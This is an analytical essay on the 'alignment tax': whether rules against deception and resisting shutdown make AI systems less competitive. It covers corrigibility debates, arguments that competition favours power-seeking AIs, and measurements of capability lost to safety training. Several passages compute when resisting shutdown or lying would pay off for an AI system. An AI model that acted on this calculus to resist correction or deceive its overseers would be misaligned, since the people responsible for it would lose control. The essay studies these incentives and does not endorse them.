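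Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single agent that enters a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational agents who are all choosing their strategies. Some markets may resemble the first case. If every hospital has a fixed policy of buying only certified systems, a developer gains by getting certified. But a rival developer chooses its strategy too, and might learn to pass the certification test without being honest. Gauthier (2013) later defended cooperation differently, arguing that rational agents should aim for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and should help to bring about the agreed outcome instead of seeking their own best reply. Someone who accepts this standard has a reason to keep agreements, but may still lose to rivals who reject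 it.

### Which limits does this reward?

Even if Gauthier is right, his argument supports only some of the limits that developers want. A constrained maximiser has no reason to be honest with someone who has nothing to offer it, but most safety constraints cover everyone. A ban on deception is supposed to protect a confused customer as well as a powerful trading partner, and to keep protecting people who can no longer do anything for the system.

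Those of Danielson's programs that always cooperate do badly, because others can recognise and exploit them. One of his successful programs, which he calls reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only when its partner would otherwise defect. In the example about security flaws, it would get 3 with another program like itself, but 4 by cheating one that always cooperates. But a system can protect itself without cheating. One that never lies can still refuse to deal with liars, so a ban on lying is less of a handicap than a rule to always cooperate.

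Commitment also helps agents that make threats. Parfit points out that if people can see one another's intentions, someone may benefit from always carrying out threats, just as they may benefit from always keeping promises. A developer that forbids its system to make threats gives up this advantage. So the ability to make visible commitments favours aligned systems only when honest dealing is worth more than extortion, which is more likely if the law punishes extortion or the victims can band together.

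### Means that help with almost any goal

The best argument that safety constraints make a system weaker comes from Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Developers forbid things because they expect a capable system to have reasons to do them, so a safety constraint is more likely than a random rule to remove the best plan. A random rule that removed one plan from a list of 1,000 would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing the best one.

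Bostrom's list of widely useful means overlaps closely with what safety constraints tend to forbid. The list includes staying in operation, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. A cautious developer might forbid a system to resist shutdown, interfere with its own retraining, modify itself without permission or gather more computing power than its task requires. If the means on the list help with almost any goal, then some of the best plans for almost any goal will break one of these rules, which would be a content cost.

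It is easy to overestimate how often the cost arises, however. Suppose a task is worth 10, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer will shut the system down before it finishes. If the system accepts this, the expected value is 9.5. If it could always resist successfully and without consequences, the value would be 10, so the rule against resisting costs 0.5. But if an attempt to resist has an even chance of failing, and failure costs 20, then resisting is worth

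0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

Accepting shutdown is worth zero in the same circumstances, so the system would do better not to resist even without the rule.

Bostrom also allows for exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it has little further need for. A rule against self-improvement would do little or nothing to weaken agents like these.

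But many of these exceptions hold only while the system is weak enough for others to catch or defeat it. In the contract example, the ban on lying becomes a disadvantage once the chance of detection falls below 20 per cent. A more capable system would be better at hiding its lies and resisting shutdown, so the same rules could become a greater disadvantage as systems improved, unless the people checking them improved too.

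The size of the loss also depends on whose goal we use to measure it. The inequality compares plans by the system's own goal, which may not be quite what its developer wanted. Suppose the developer shuts the system down in that 5 per cent of cases because it is about to make a mistake that would cost the company 40. Accepting shutdown then loses an average of 0.5 by the system's own goal, but saves the company an average of 2. Customers may also prefer a product with a working off switch, just as the firms in the earlier example preferred an honest negotiator.

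This defence of the off switch assumes that the people using it are right. If they are wrong and the system is right, switching it off loses the company whatever the system would have achieved. If AI systems come to understand most situations better than people do, a large share of interventions could be mistakes.

### Wei Dai and Christiano on corrigibility

Wei Dai quotes a definition of corrigibility from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation. A corrigible system cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it "despite default incentives for rational agents to resist". It also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or reports the fault, and ensures that people can correct any new systems it builds. The definition assumes that corrigibility goes against what instrumental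 convergence would lead an agent to do.

Corrigibility can also conflict with commitment. Bostrom's promise-keeper is trustworthy partly because it has a reason to protect its goal from changes. If its developer can change that goal at any time, a partner has to trust the developer as well as the system, so two AI systems couldn't rely only on inspecting each other. The conflict may be manageable, since contracts and courts already make companies keep some of their promises.

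In the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argues that there is a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility (respecting a user's short-term preferences) and long-term competitiveness. When people plan, they may not understand a complicated strategy or realise that some resource will be valuable later. A system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands what its user ultimately wants and pursues it with superhuman planning. Unaligned rivals could take advantage of the user's errors.

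Christiano replies that he has in mind something like a wish to make money and remain in control of the company, or even to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a preference such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". A system with the broader goal can choose the car company or something better. It can also postpone the hardest questions by getting into a good position and then asking the user what to do with it.

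Wei Dai suspects that Christiano uses "short-term preferences" in two senses. In Christiano's earlier writing, one kind of corrigible AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals that would serve the user's long-term values better. Preferences this narrow make a system look safe, but the argument that it is competitive relies on a broader one, the wish for flexible influence. If the argument switches between the two senses, it doesn't show that one system can be both safe and competitive.

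Christiano answers that he intended the narrow designs as steps in training a more capable system, not as the system people would finally use. The preferences that count are the ones a person would have on reflection. He gives the example of someone who can't tell whether they are still in control of a situation. The system should do what they would recognise as keeping them in control if they understood what was going on, not just make them feel in control.

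Wei Dai points out that this version of corrigibility seems very different from MIRI's. Someone might press the shutdown button while the system believes, rightly or wrongly, that they would want it to keep running if they thought about it more. If the system acts on that belief, it resists shutdown. Christiano agrees that satisfying the preferences people would have on reflection isn't the same as being corrigible, and that people might, on reflection, prefer a system that isn't corrigible. He suggests it may still be worth enforcing corrigibility in all cases, to protect against error.

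This concession means that safety still makes a system somewhat less useful. A system that always obeys the button will sometimes stop when continuing would have been better for its user. A system that obeys only when it agrees avoids that loss, but then the button gives no protection when the system has misunderstood its user, which is when people need it most.

Wei Dai illustrates the competitive problem with a game of chess against a superhuman AI. A human player can see that the opponent is gaining better positions but can't stop this except by handing every decision to another AI that simply tries to win. A player who insists on understanding each move before making it will lose.

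Wei Dai also describes an intermediate possibility, in which a person who does not fully understand a plan might still be able to evaluate it with the help of other AI systems. A chess player could use several independent programs to check whether a move is sound, and a company could have separate systems check a business plan for hidden risks. People could then use strategies that no human could have invented, but checking them would take time, and the check would be only as trustworthy as the systems that did it.

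Wei Dai's argument is convincing against a system that may only do what its user already understands. Such a system would lose to a much better planner in any contest that resembled chess. Christiano shows that corrigibility doesn't have to be so restrictive, because people can want a system to gather influence for them and can ask it to keep them in control. But neither shows how much weaker such a system would still be. That depends on how often people would stop a system that was right, how much would be lost each time, and how long it takes to check plans, and the discussion contains no estimate of any of these. Christiano also doesn't solve the practical problem of getting a system to learn what people would want on reflection. He agrees that a system might not try to do the right thing in the first place, and regards this as the main way his approach could fail.

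## Does competition favour systems that want power for its own sake?

A ban on lying or resisting shutdown removes some ways of gaining power. A system might also fall behind because power isn't its final goal. A paperclip maximiser gathers resources to make paperclips, and a humane system gathers them for people, so at some point each has to stop gathering resources and start using them. A system that wanted resources and intelligence for their own sake would never have to stop. Nick Land argues that such systems will win in the end, whatever goals developers start with.

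### Means that turn into ends

Land begins with instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described several of the means involved as basic AI drives before Bostrom wrote about them. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's view that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" rather than only serving other goals.

Land cites the history of life as evidence: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." (A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth.) Sweet food, for example, gave our ancestors energy, so those who liked it left more descendants. People now want sweetness for itself, even in drinks that contain no energy.

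Pollack accepts that this may be true if nature is all there is. He objects to Land's next claim, that anyone who looks for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, and calls it a statement of faith. He adds that if nature has no higher purpose, people can choose whatever goals they like, and he would choose human ones.

Evolutionary history also supports Land's argument less than it seems to. If evolution turns means into ends, it has produced many different ends, including music, friendship and love of children, and most are neither intelligence nor power. Land's argument therefore also depends on competition removing all the other ends.

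In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas describes how competition could favour a system that only wants to survive. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses its goal through a programming error and now tries only to go on existing. Because it spends nothing on paperclips, it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually replaces them. Berglas compares a goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which someone skilful may keep upright for a long time but which won't stand up again by itself once it falls.

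Land also has an argument about what a thinking being should want. He offers Yudkowsky's Gandhi a different pill, which would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. For Land, refusing means trusting something other than intelligence to decide what is right, and those who refuse will lose to those who don't. But Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first study how thinking changes people's values. This caution would take time, so caring about one's goals may be a disadvantage under competition, but Land hasn't shown that it is a large one.

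### What it costs to keep a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's argument without claiming that intelligence will make a system kind. It accepts that a system could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

The essay's case rests on the work needed to translate a narrow goal into new concepts. What counts as a paperclip is clear enough to someone ordering a box of them. A system that could rearrange matter atom by atom would have to decide whether a microscopic loop of wire, or one that holds its shape for only a millisecond, counts as a paperclip. It would also have to keep wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident in its training. Likewise, a humane system might have to decide whether a simulated person is a person.

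The obvious reply is that an agent can value intelligence as a means, like Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which studies electromagnetism to make more paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes this, but argues that what matters is which motives survive as a system reflects on itself and encounters the unexpected.

This response leaves a gap, because competition selects systems only by their behaviour. If a system that values intelligence as a means and one that values it for its own sake behave the same way, neither has an advantage. Their behaviour differs when more intelligence stops being useful. Suppose each has 100 units of energy to divide between thinking and building ships, and the best division for winning is 60 for thinking and 40 for ships. A paperclip maximiser that wants to win will choose that division, but a system that values intelligence for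 its own sake might put 80 units into thinking and lose because it has too few ships.

A commenter under the essay makes a similar point about ants, which thrive without being very intelligent. Huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly, using few resources, might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is a good answer about ants, but it doesn't show that more intelligence is always worth the resources it takes. At most, competition favours the amount of intelligence that helps a system win, and an agent with almost any long-term goal would want that much anyway.

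*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also uses humans as evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants now map radiation left over from the early universe. The essay infers that goals become broader as minds become more capable. But its other examples include birth control and monasteries. Reflection may have changed a monk's goals a great deal, but not in a way that leaves more descendants. These cases suggest that intelligence can weaken evolution's influence on goals, which counts against the idea that intelligence moves every agent towards whatever is most competitive.

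### Every fixed goal has this problem

If keeping a goal puts a system at a disadvantage, this also applies to unaligned systems with fixed goals, whether they want paperclips or profit. The essay's argument therefore implies that both these systems and aligned ones will lose to a system that wants capability for its own sake. It gives no general reason to expect aligned systems to lose to unaligned ones.

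A humane system that aimed for flexible influence, as the strategy-stealing assumption requires, could leave many questions about human welfare until later, so it might have less work to do at first in translating its goals into plans. A paperclip maximiser could also postpone some decisions about paperclips, so this gives neither a clear advantage.

This is only partly reassuring. If one system in a thousand wanted power for its own sake, and this let it grow faster than the rest, it could eventually control nearly everything. How soon this happened would depend on how much faster it grew.

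### A winner that ends the contest

Selection needs rivals, and the first very powerful system might use its lead to stop anyone from building another. If that system had a pointless goal, a better competitor would never appear. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this "the real crux" and accepts that it could happen. It replies that a system without rivals would still have to think hard to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and control its descendants. In the discussion, the author adds that no empire has escaped this pressure, and that the British Empire was very inventive at its height but later weakened and broke up.

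The reply explains why a lone ruler would need intelligence, but the ruler could still value it only as a means. Empires are also a doubtful comparison. They broke up partly because rulers died and distant governors had their own ambitions, whereas an AI might govern through copies of itself that shared its goal.

Such a system could also protect its goal against accidental change. A commenter under Berglas's post suggests storing the source code on several drives that a wired mechanism keeps identical. Suppose a system keeps three copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The safeguard can fail only if at least two copies go wrong at once. If the errors are independent, the probability is

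3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. This protects the words or numbers that describe the goal. It doesn't stop the system from coming to interpret them differently, which is the kind of change that *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* emphasises.

The essay says the situation would be "much less comforting" if a single ruler locked in a simple goal before selection could act. It also lists three results that would be evidence against its argument: increasingly capable models keep exactly to their training targets while their picture of the world changes, self-modifying systems protect inherited goals without starting to seek more options for their own sake, or reflection usually leaves narrow goals intact, in people or in AIs.

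These tests are useful in principle, but researchers would first have to agree on what a model's training target was and what counted as a new picture of the world. One commenter finds the argument plausible but admits having trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

### Agents that burn what they win

Carlsmith's talk has a more extreme example of an agent that wants power for its own sake. Locust-like value systems, as he calls them, want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. If a locust and a paperclip maximiser were spreading from galaxy to galaxy, either could burn a whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip maximiser would normally refuse because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips, but the locust would burn it because it has no other use for it.

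A 1 per cent difference in speed could decide who arrived first. A ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 1,111 million years to cross a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A ship 1 per cent faster would arrive about 11 million years earlier.

Carlsmith separates this problem from races that everyone involved would prefer to stop. Suppose two paperclip maximisers compete for 1,000 galaxies, each containing 100 units of material. Either can travel faster by burning 40 units from every galaxy it takes. If both travel at the same speed, they take 500 galaxies each, but if only one burns material, it takes all 1,000.

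| | Material left for the first agent | Material left for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns material | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Only the first burns material | 60,000 | 0 |
| Only the second burns material | 0 | 60,000 |
| Both burn material | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Each agent does better by burning material, whatever the other does, so without an agreement each will end up with 30,000 units. Both would prefer a treaty that left each with 50,000. Carlsmith is optimistic about many races of this kind, including some arms races, because everyone has a reason to look for an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

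If the second agent is a locust, it gains nothing from the treaty, because it wants to burn things as fast as possible. The paperclip maximiser then has to burn material too. This lets it keep up but leaves it worse off, with 30,000 units. If keeping up required burning all 100 units in every galaxy, copying the locust wouldn't help the maximiser, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from.

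The example depends on the locust caring how quickly it burns things. A locust that cared about how much it burned, but not how quickly, might accept a border and burn only its own half. Carlsmith admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he can choose whichever value system would do best against good values. He sees some hope in this, because real competition may never produce that value system.

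An audience member asked Carlsmith about agents that were only partly like locusts. He replied that competition might still push them to become more like locusts, and that the same arguments for restraining competition would apply. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land.

### If defence is easier than attack

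Locusts would be less dangerous if holding a galaxy were much easier than taking one. A peaceful agent could then protect its territory with a small part of its resources and use the rest as it liked. If attack were easier, it would have to match the weapons of locusts that were willing to spend everything on them.

Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that war in space favours defenders, but he is less sure. A commenter under the transcript of his talk gives defence about an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage, and estimates that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. The two figures are consistent if peaceful agents keep everything when defence has the advantage and lose everything when it doesn't. Both are one person's judgement, and nobody has experience of such a war.

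Strong defences also protect only the territory an agent already has, so they don't help it win a race to unclaimed galaxies. The same commenter worries that a rush to launch space probes could penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first.

### Selection without locusts

Competition could wear away good values even if no agent wanted power for its own sake. Bostrom described how this might happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), eight years before *The Superintelligent Will*. In one scenario, people become computer programs and hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it more efficiently. Eventually nobody conscious is left, although the economy continues to grow. In another, minds spend all their time working because those that make time for play, art or friendship can't compete.

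Bostrom's scenarios don't require anyone to prefer these outcomes. The minds that spend the least on other things simply become more common.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI development can meet all three conditions, because developers build many different models, base new ones on those that succeed, and abandon those that don't. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

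But the result depends on what the people choosing the systems reward. Berglas points out that a domestic horse should be fast and a pig should be fat, because their owners decide which animals live and breed. He thinks people shape AI programs similarly, as long as they control which ones to develop. If buyers value honesty and can recognise it, selection will favour honest systems. Hendrycks's prediction is most convincing where a bad trait, such as deception, could spread because buyers can't detect it or because it helps them at someone else's expense.

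### The reply from patience

Berglas's paperclip makers lose because they keep making paperclips during the contest. A commenter under his post extends the argument to any system that wants something besides power. The commenter doubts that a system that divides its growth between gaining power and another goal, such as making paperclips, could keep up with one that only gains power, and notes that a friendly AI would have the same difficulty.

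Another commenter replies that the answer depends on patience. A paperclip maximiser that values one paperclip today as much as two in 100 years would rather invest its resources than make paperclips now, as long as those resources double in less than 100 years. A system that wants power could easily be less patient. If it values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow, it will take risks that a patient system would avoid. The commenter therefore expects the paperclip maximiser to win more often.

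An agent can be patient about almost any long-term goal. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that selection will eventually favour agents that take a very long view, which would suit a humane agent as well as a paperclip maximiser. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in his 2012 essay *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* that agents that want a happy universe can concentrate on spreading first and create most of the happiness later, in places they already hold.

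Patience works best for a goal such as creating as much happiness as possible, no matter when. It works less well for people who want good lives now. It also doesn't help if an agent can only win a galaxy by using it up, since nothing will be left to enjoy later, or if winning requires something the agent refuses to do, such as enslaving others.

### One-off and compounding costs

A one-time disadvantage has very different effects from one that slows growth. Suppose an aligned system and its rival start with equal resources, and the aligned system immediately loses 10 per cent. If both then grow at the same rate, the aligned system will always have 90 per cent as much as its rival, so its share of the total will stay at 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47 per cent.

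Now suppose the aligned system loses nothing at the start, but its rate of doubling is 5 per cent slower. By the time the rival has doubled its resources n times, the aligned system has doubled its own 0.95n times. The aligned system's share of the total is then

1 / (1 + 2^(0.05n))

After 20 of the rival's doublings, the aligned system has doubled 19 times. It then has half as much as its rival, or one third of the total. After 100, it has doubled 95 times, and the rival has 2⁵ = 32 times as much.

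| Number of times the rival has doubled | Aligned system's share after a one-off 10% loss | Aligned system's share if it doubles 5% more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 41% |
| 20 | 47% | 33% |
| 40 | 47% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 3% |

The slower growth becomes worse than the one-off loss after about three doublings. But 100 doublings is enough growth to turn one kilogram into more than half the mass of the Sun. If the aligned system doubled only 0.1 per cent more slowly, it would still have about 48 per cent of the total after 100 doublings. Starting shares matter as well. If aligned systems began with 99 per cent of all resources and doubled 5 per cent more slowly, they would still have about three quarters by then.

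The importance of any cost of safety depends mainly on whether it grows with the system. A delay is a one-off loss if everyone keeps growing at the same rate. If resources double every year, a developer that starts six weeks late will remain about 8 per cent behind. Feeding a given population takes a fixed amount of resources. If it took 1 per cent of a system's resources today, it would take about 0.001 per cent after ten doublings.

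The work of translating a goal into new concepts may shrink in the same way. Once a system has worked out what "human welfare" means in a new theory of physics, it can copy the answer to all its machines. This work would keep slowing the system's growth only if major changes in its picture of the world came faster and faster, or if each change became harder to deal with as the system grew. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives no reason to expect either, so its argument looks weaker once this work is compared with a growing system's resources.

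Other disadvantages could compound. If people spend a fixed fraction of their resources every year, or insist on checking every plan, growth will be slower in every period. Guarding against changes in values could have the same effect if each new copy of a system needs its own checks. Carlsmith suggests that agents who don't care what their successors value could skip these checks. Nobody knows how much faster this would let them grow, but even a small difference would matter if growth continued for long enough.

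A one-off disadvantage can still be decisive if the leader can end the contest. The commenter who gave the reply from patience thinks a friendly AI would take longer to build, and that a few days' head start could be enough for an unfriendly one to win. The two systems would then never reach the long period of equal growth in which a 10 per cent loss stays at 10 per cent.

### Limiting the competition

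Good agents may be unable to bargain with locusts, and waiting won't help if the locusts use up all the resources first. Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent or limit the competition. People might ban creating agents with locust-like values, or stop such agents from becoming dangerously powerful. They might also need to limit space colonisation, reproduction, new technology or military power.

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits evolution rewarded. A country that restrained itself while others did not would lose ground, so he thought the policy would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. Hendrycks's proposals are less centralised. He recommends designing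 AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

The growth example shows that the necessary limits might be quite small. If a rival's resources double while an aligned system's grow by a factor of 2^0.95, a levy of t on the rival would equalise their growth when

2 × (1 − t) = 2^0.95

This gives a tax of about 3.4 per cent each time the rival doubles. A tax at that rate would not require a tyranny, but it wouldn't stop a rival that could hide its resources or refuse to pay.

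Carlsmith finds the stronger limits frightening. He compares them to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He says people who ask for more control usually imagine the best version of it, but they might get a totalitarian state, or a world where nobody is free to experiment and nothing improves. The controllers would also have to notice dangerous values developing inside their own institutions, which might require more foresight than anyone has. Carlsmith accepts that a restrained civilisation could still lose to an alien one that had spent its whole history maximising power, but he guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

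People would need some idea of how bad the alternative was before choosing such measures. Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they might be highly intelligent, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. But they would also keep fighting wars, and might have no use for love or beauty. He thinks this future could be bad enough that the best outcomes would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where it involves locust-like values, despite the dangers of that control.

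Limits would be easiest to impose early, while both sides are about equally strong. Once the rival had 32 times as much, the aligned system would be unable to tax it.

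## How much does safety training cost current models?

Researchers can measure one part of the alignment tax directly by testing a model before and after training it to behave more safely. If its scores fall, that method lowered that model's performance on those tests. This doesn't show that safety must lower performance, because another method might avoid the loss. If the scores don't fall, the weak claim that every aligned system carries some tax could still be true, because someone could still build an unaligned model that does better.

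The answer also depends on how researchers define the tax. Suppose a model's average score rises from 60 to 63 after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score before training minus the score after, which gives −3. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only falls in reasoning performance, so its tax would be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax, which assumes the answer to a question that needs evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead treats the trade-off as appearing under particular training and testing methods, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss.

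### Early results

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which raised the possibility that aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones.

A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also gave more truthful and less toxic answers, and their scores on public language benchmarks fell only slightly. The training therefore slightly reduced performance as measured by benchmarks, but greatly improved it as measured by people's preferences.

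Other researchers found larger losses. The 2025 survey describes work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of models from before and after the training, but it still left a slight loss.

### Reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an ordinary language model that other researchers had given extra training in reasoning, and trained it on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

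Huang and colleagues compared two sets of training examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds. To measure capability, they averaged scores on three tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. To measure safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge how many answers were harmful.

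| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more reasoning ability than its reasoning training had given it. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability far less, but it cut harmful answers by only about half. Both took little computing, with training on eight graphics processors lasting about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain.

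The size of the loss did not depend only on how much safer a model became. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on a second model, DeepSeek32B, its score on the science test fell by only 1 point, from 55.6 to 54.6 per cent, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

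Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. But they suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the SafeChain examples, which a related DeepSeek model had generated, probably resembled its own output.

Xie and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, restored the original wording wherever the new version rambled or commented on the task, then trained the model on the results. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts.

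| Safety data | Reasoning points lost, original wording | Reasoning points lost, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording the examples removed about 77 per cent of the loss for DirectRefusal, 58 per cent for R1-ACT and 20 per cent for STAR-1, with little or no effect on safety. In further experiments, adding more of the original examples moved the model further from its starting point and reduced its reasoning ability, while raising the share of reworded examples had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that unfamiliar wording causes much of the damage. It doesn't cause all of it, because the model still lost at least 9 points with every dataset.

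Almost all of these losses are a pointing cost, meaning they come from how the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. Solving an algebra problem doesn't require giving a harmful answer, so a model that refused harmful requests but was otherwise unchanged would score as well as before. The experiments show that crude training can do a lot of damage, but they can't show whether refusing harmful requests would itself put a system at a disadvantage.

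Other methods may involve an even smaller tradeoff. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusal, then has it generate its own safety examples. This made Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time.

Comparisons between finished models are also evidence against a fixed trade-off. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested how well 32 models resisted attempts to make them misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Reasoning training had made Huang and colleagues' model much less safe, so its effect must depend on how developers do it. But this comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models' makers also used different data and safety training.

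### Letting AI look for cheaper methods

If the loss depends on the method, developers could reduce it by searching for better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to do this search. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

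The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour and also worked on tests the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. The knowledge score stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and the mathematics score did so in seven. The largest fall in mathematics was 10 points, in the model trained not to exploit loopholes in its task.

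Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, because the test used only 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues note that it would usually miss a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The results therefore rule out a collapse in capability, but not a smaller change.

Ten falls out of ten are harder to dismiss. If the training had no effect, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, the probability that all ten would fall is

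(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The cases weren't fully independent, because the researchers used the same prompts throughout and only five models. Even if we count only five independent cases, the probability is just 1 in 32. So these methods probably did reduce an ability that customers care about.

Finding methods that avoid a large loss of capability also took some searching. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score. The comparison wasn't equal, because the agents could try one method after another while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour each in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960, not counting the graphics processors.

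A further experiment used a model much closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing safety data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so these examples don't account for the whole score. The score also covers only the same ten kinds of bad behaviour. But if the approach holds up, AI could make reducing known failures much cheaper.

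### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs that a conversation concerns cybersecurity. In the second, a separate AI model reviews the flagged conversations and helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, on most interfaces Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, takes over from Fable 5.1.

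On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error and may be partly due to chance. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, showed a similar gap, at 45 and 42 per cent. Some of the tasks involve computational biology, so the safeguards may have interrupted legitimate work. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 5, at 52.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3 per cent on the public leaderboard, so a product's safeguards can measurably lower its score and still leave it ahead of some rivals.

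The effect is much greater in cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test involving the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports no such results for Fable 5.1, because its safeguards consistently intervened on tests of this kind and it performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8.

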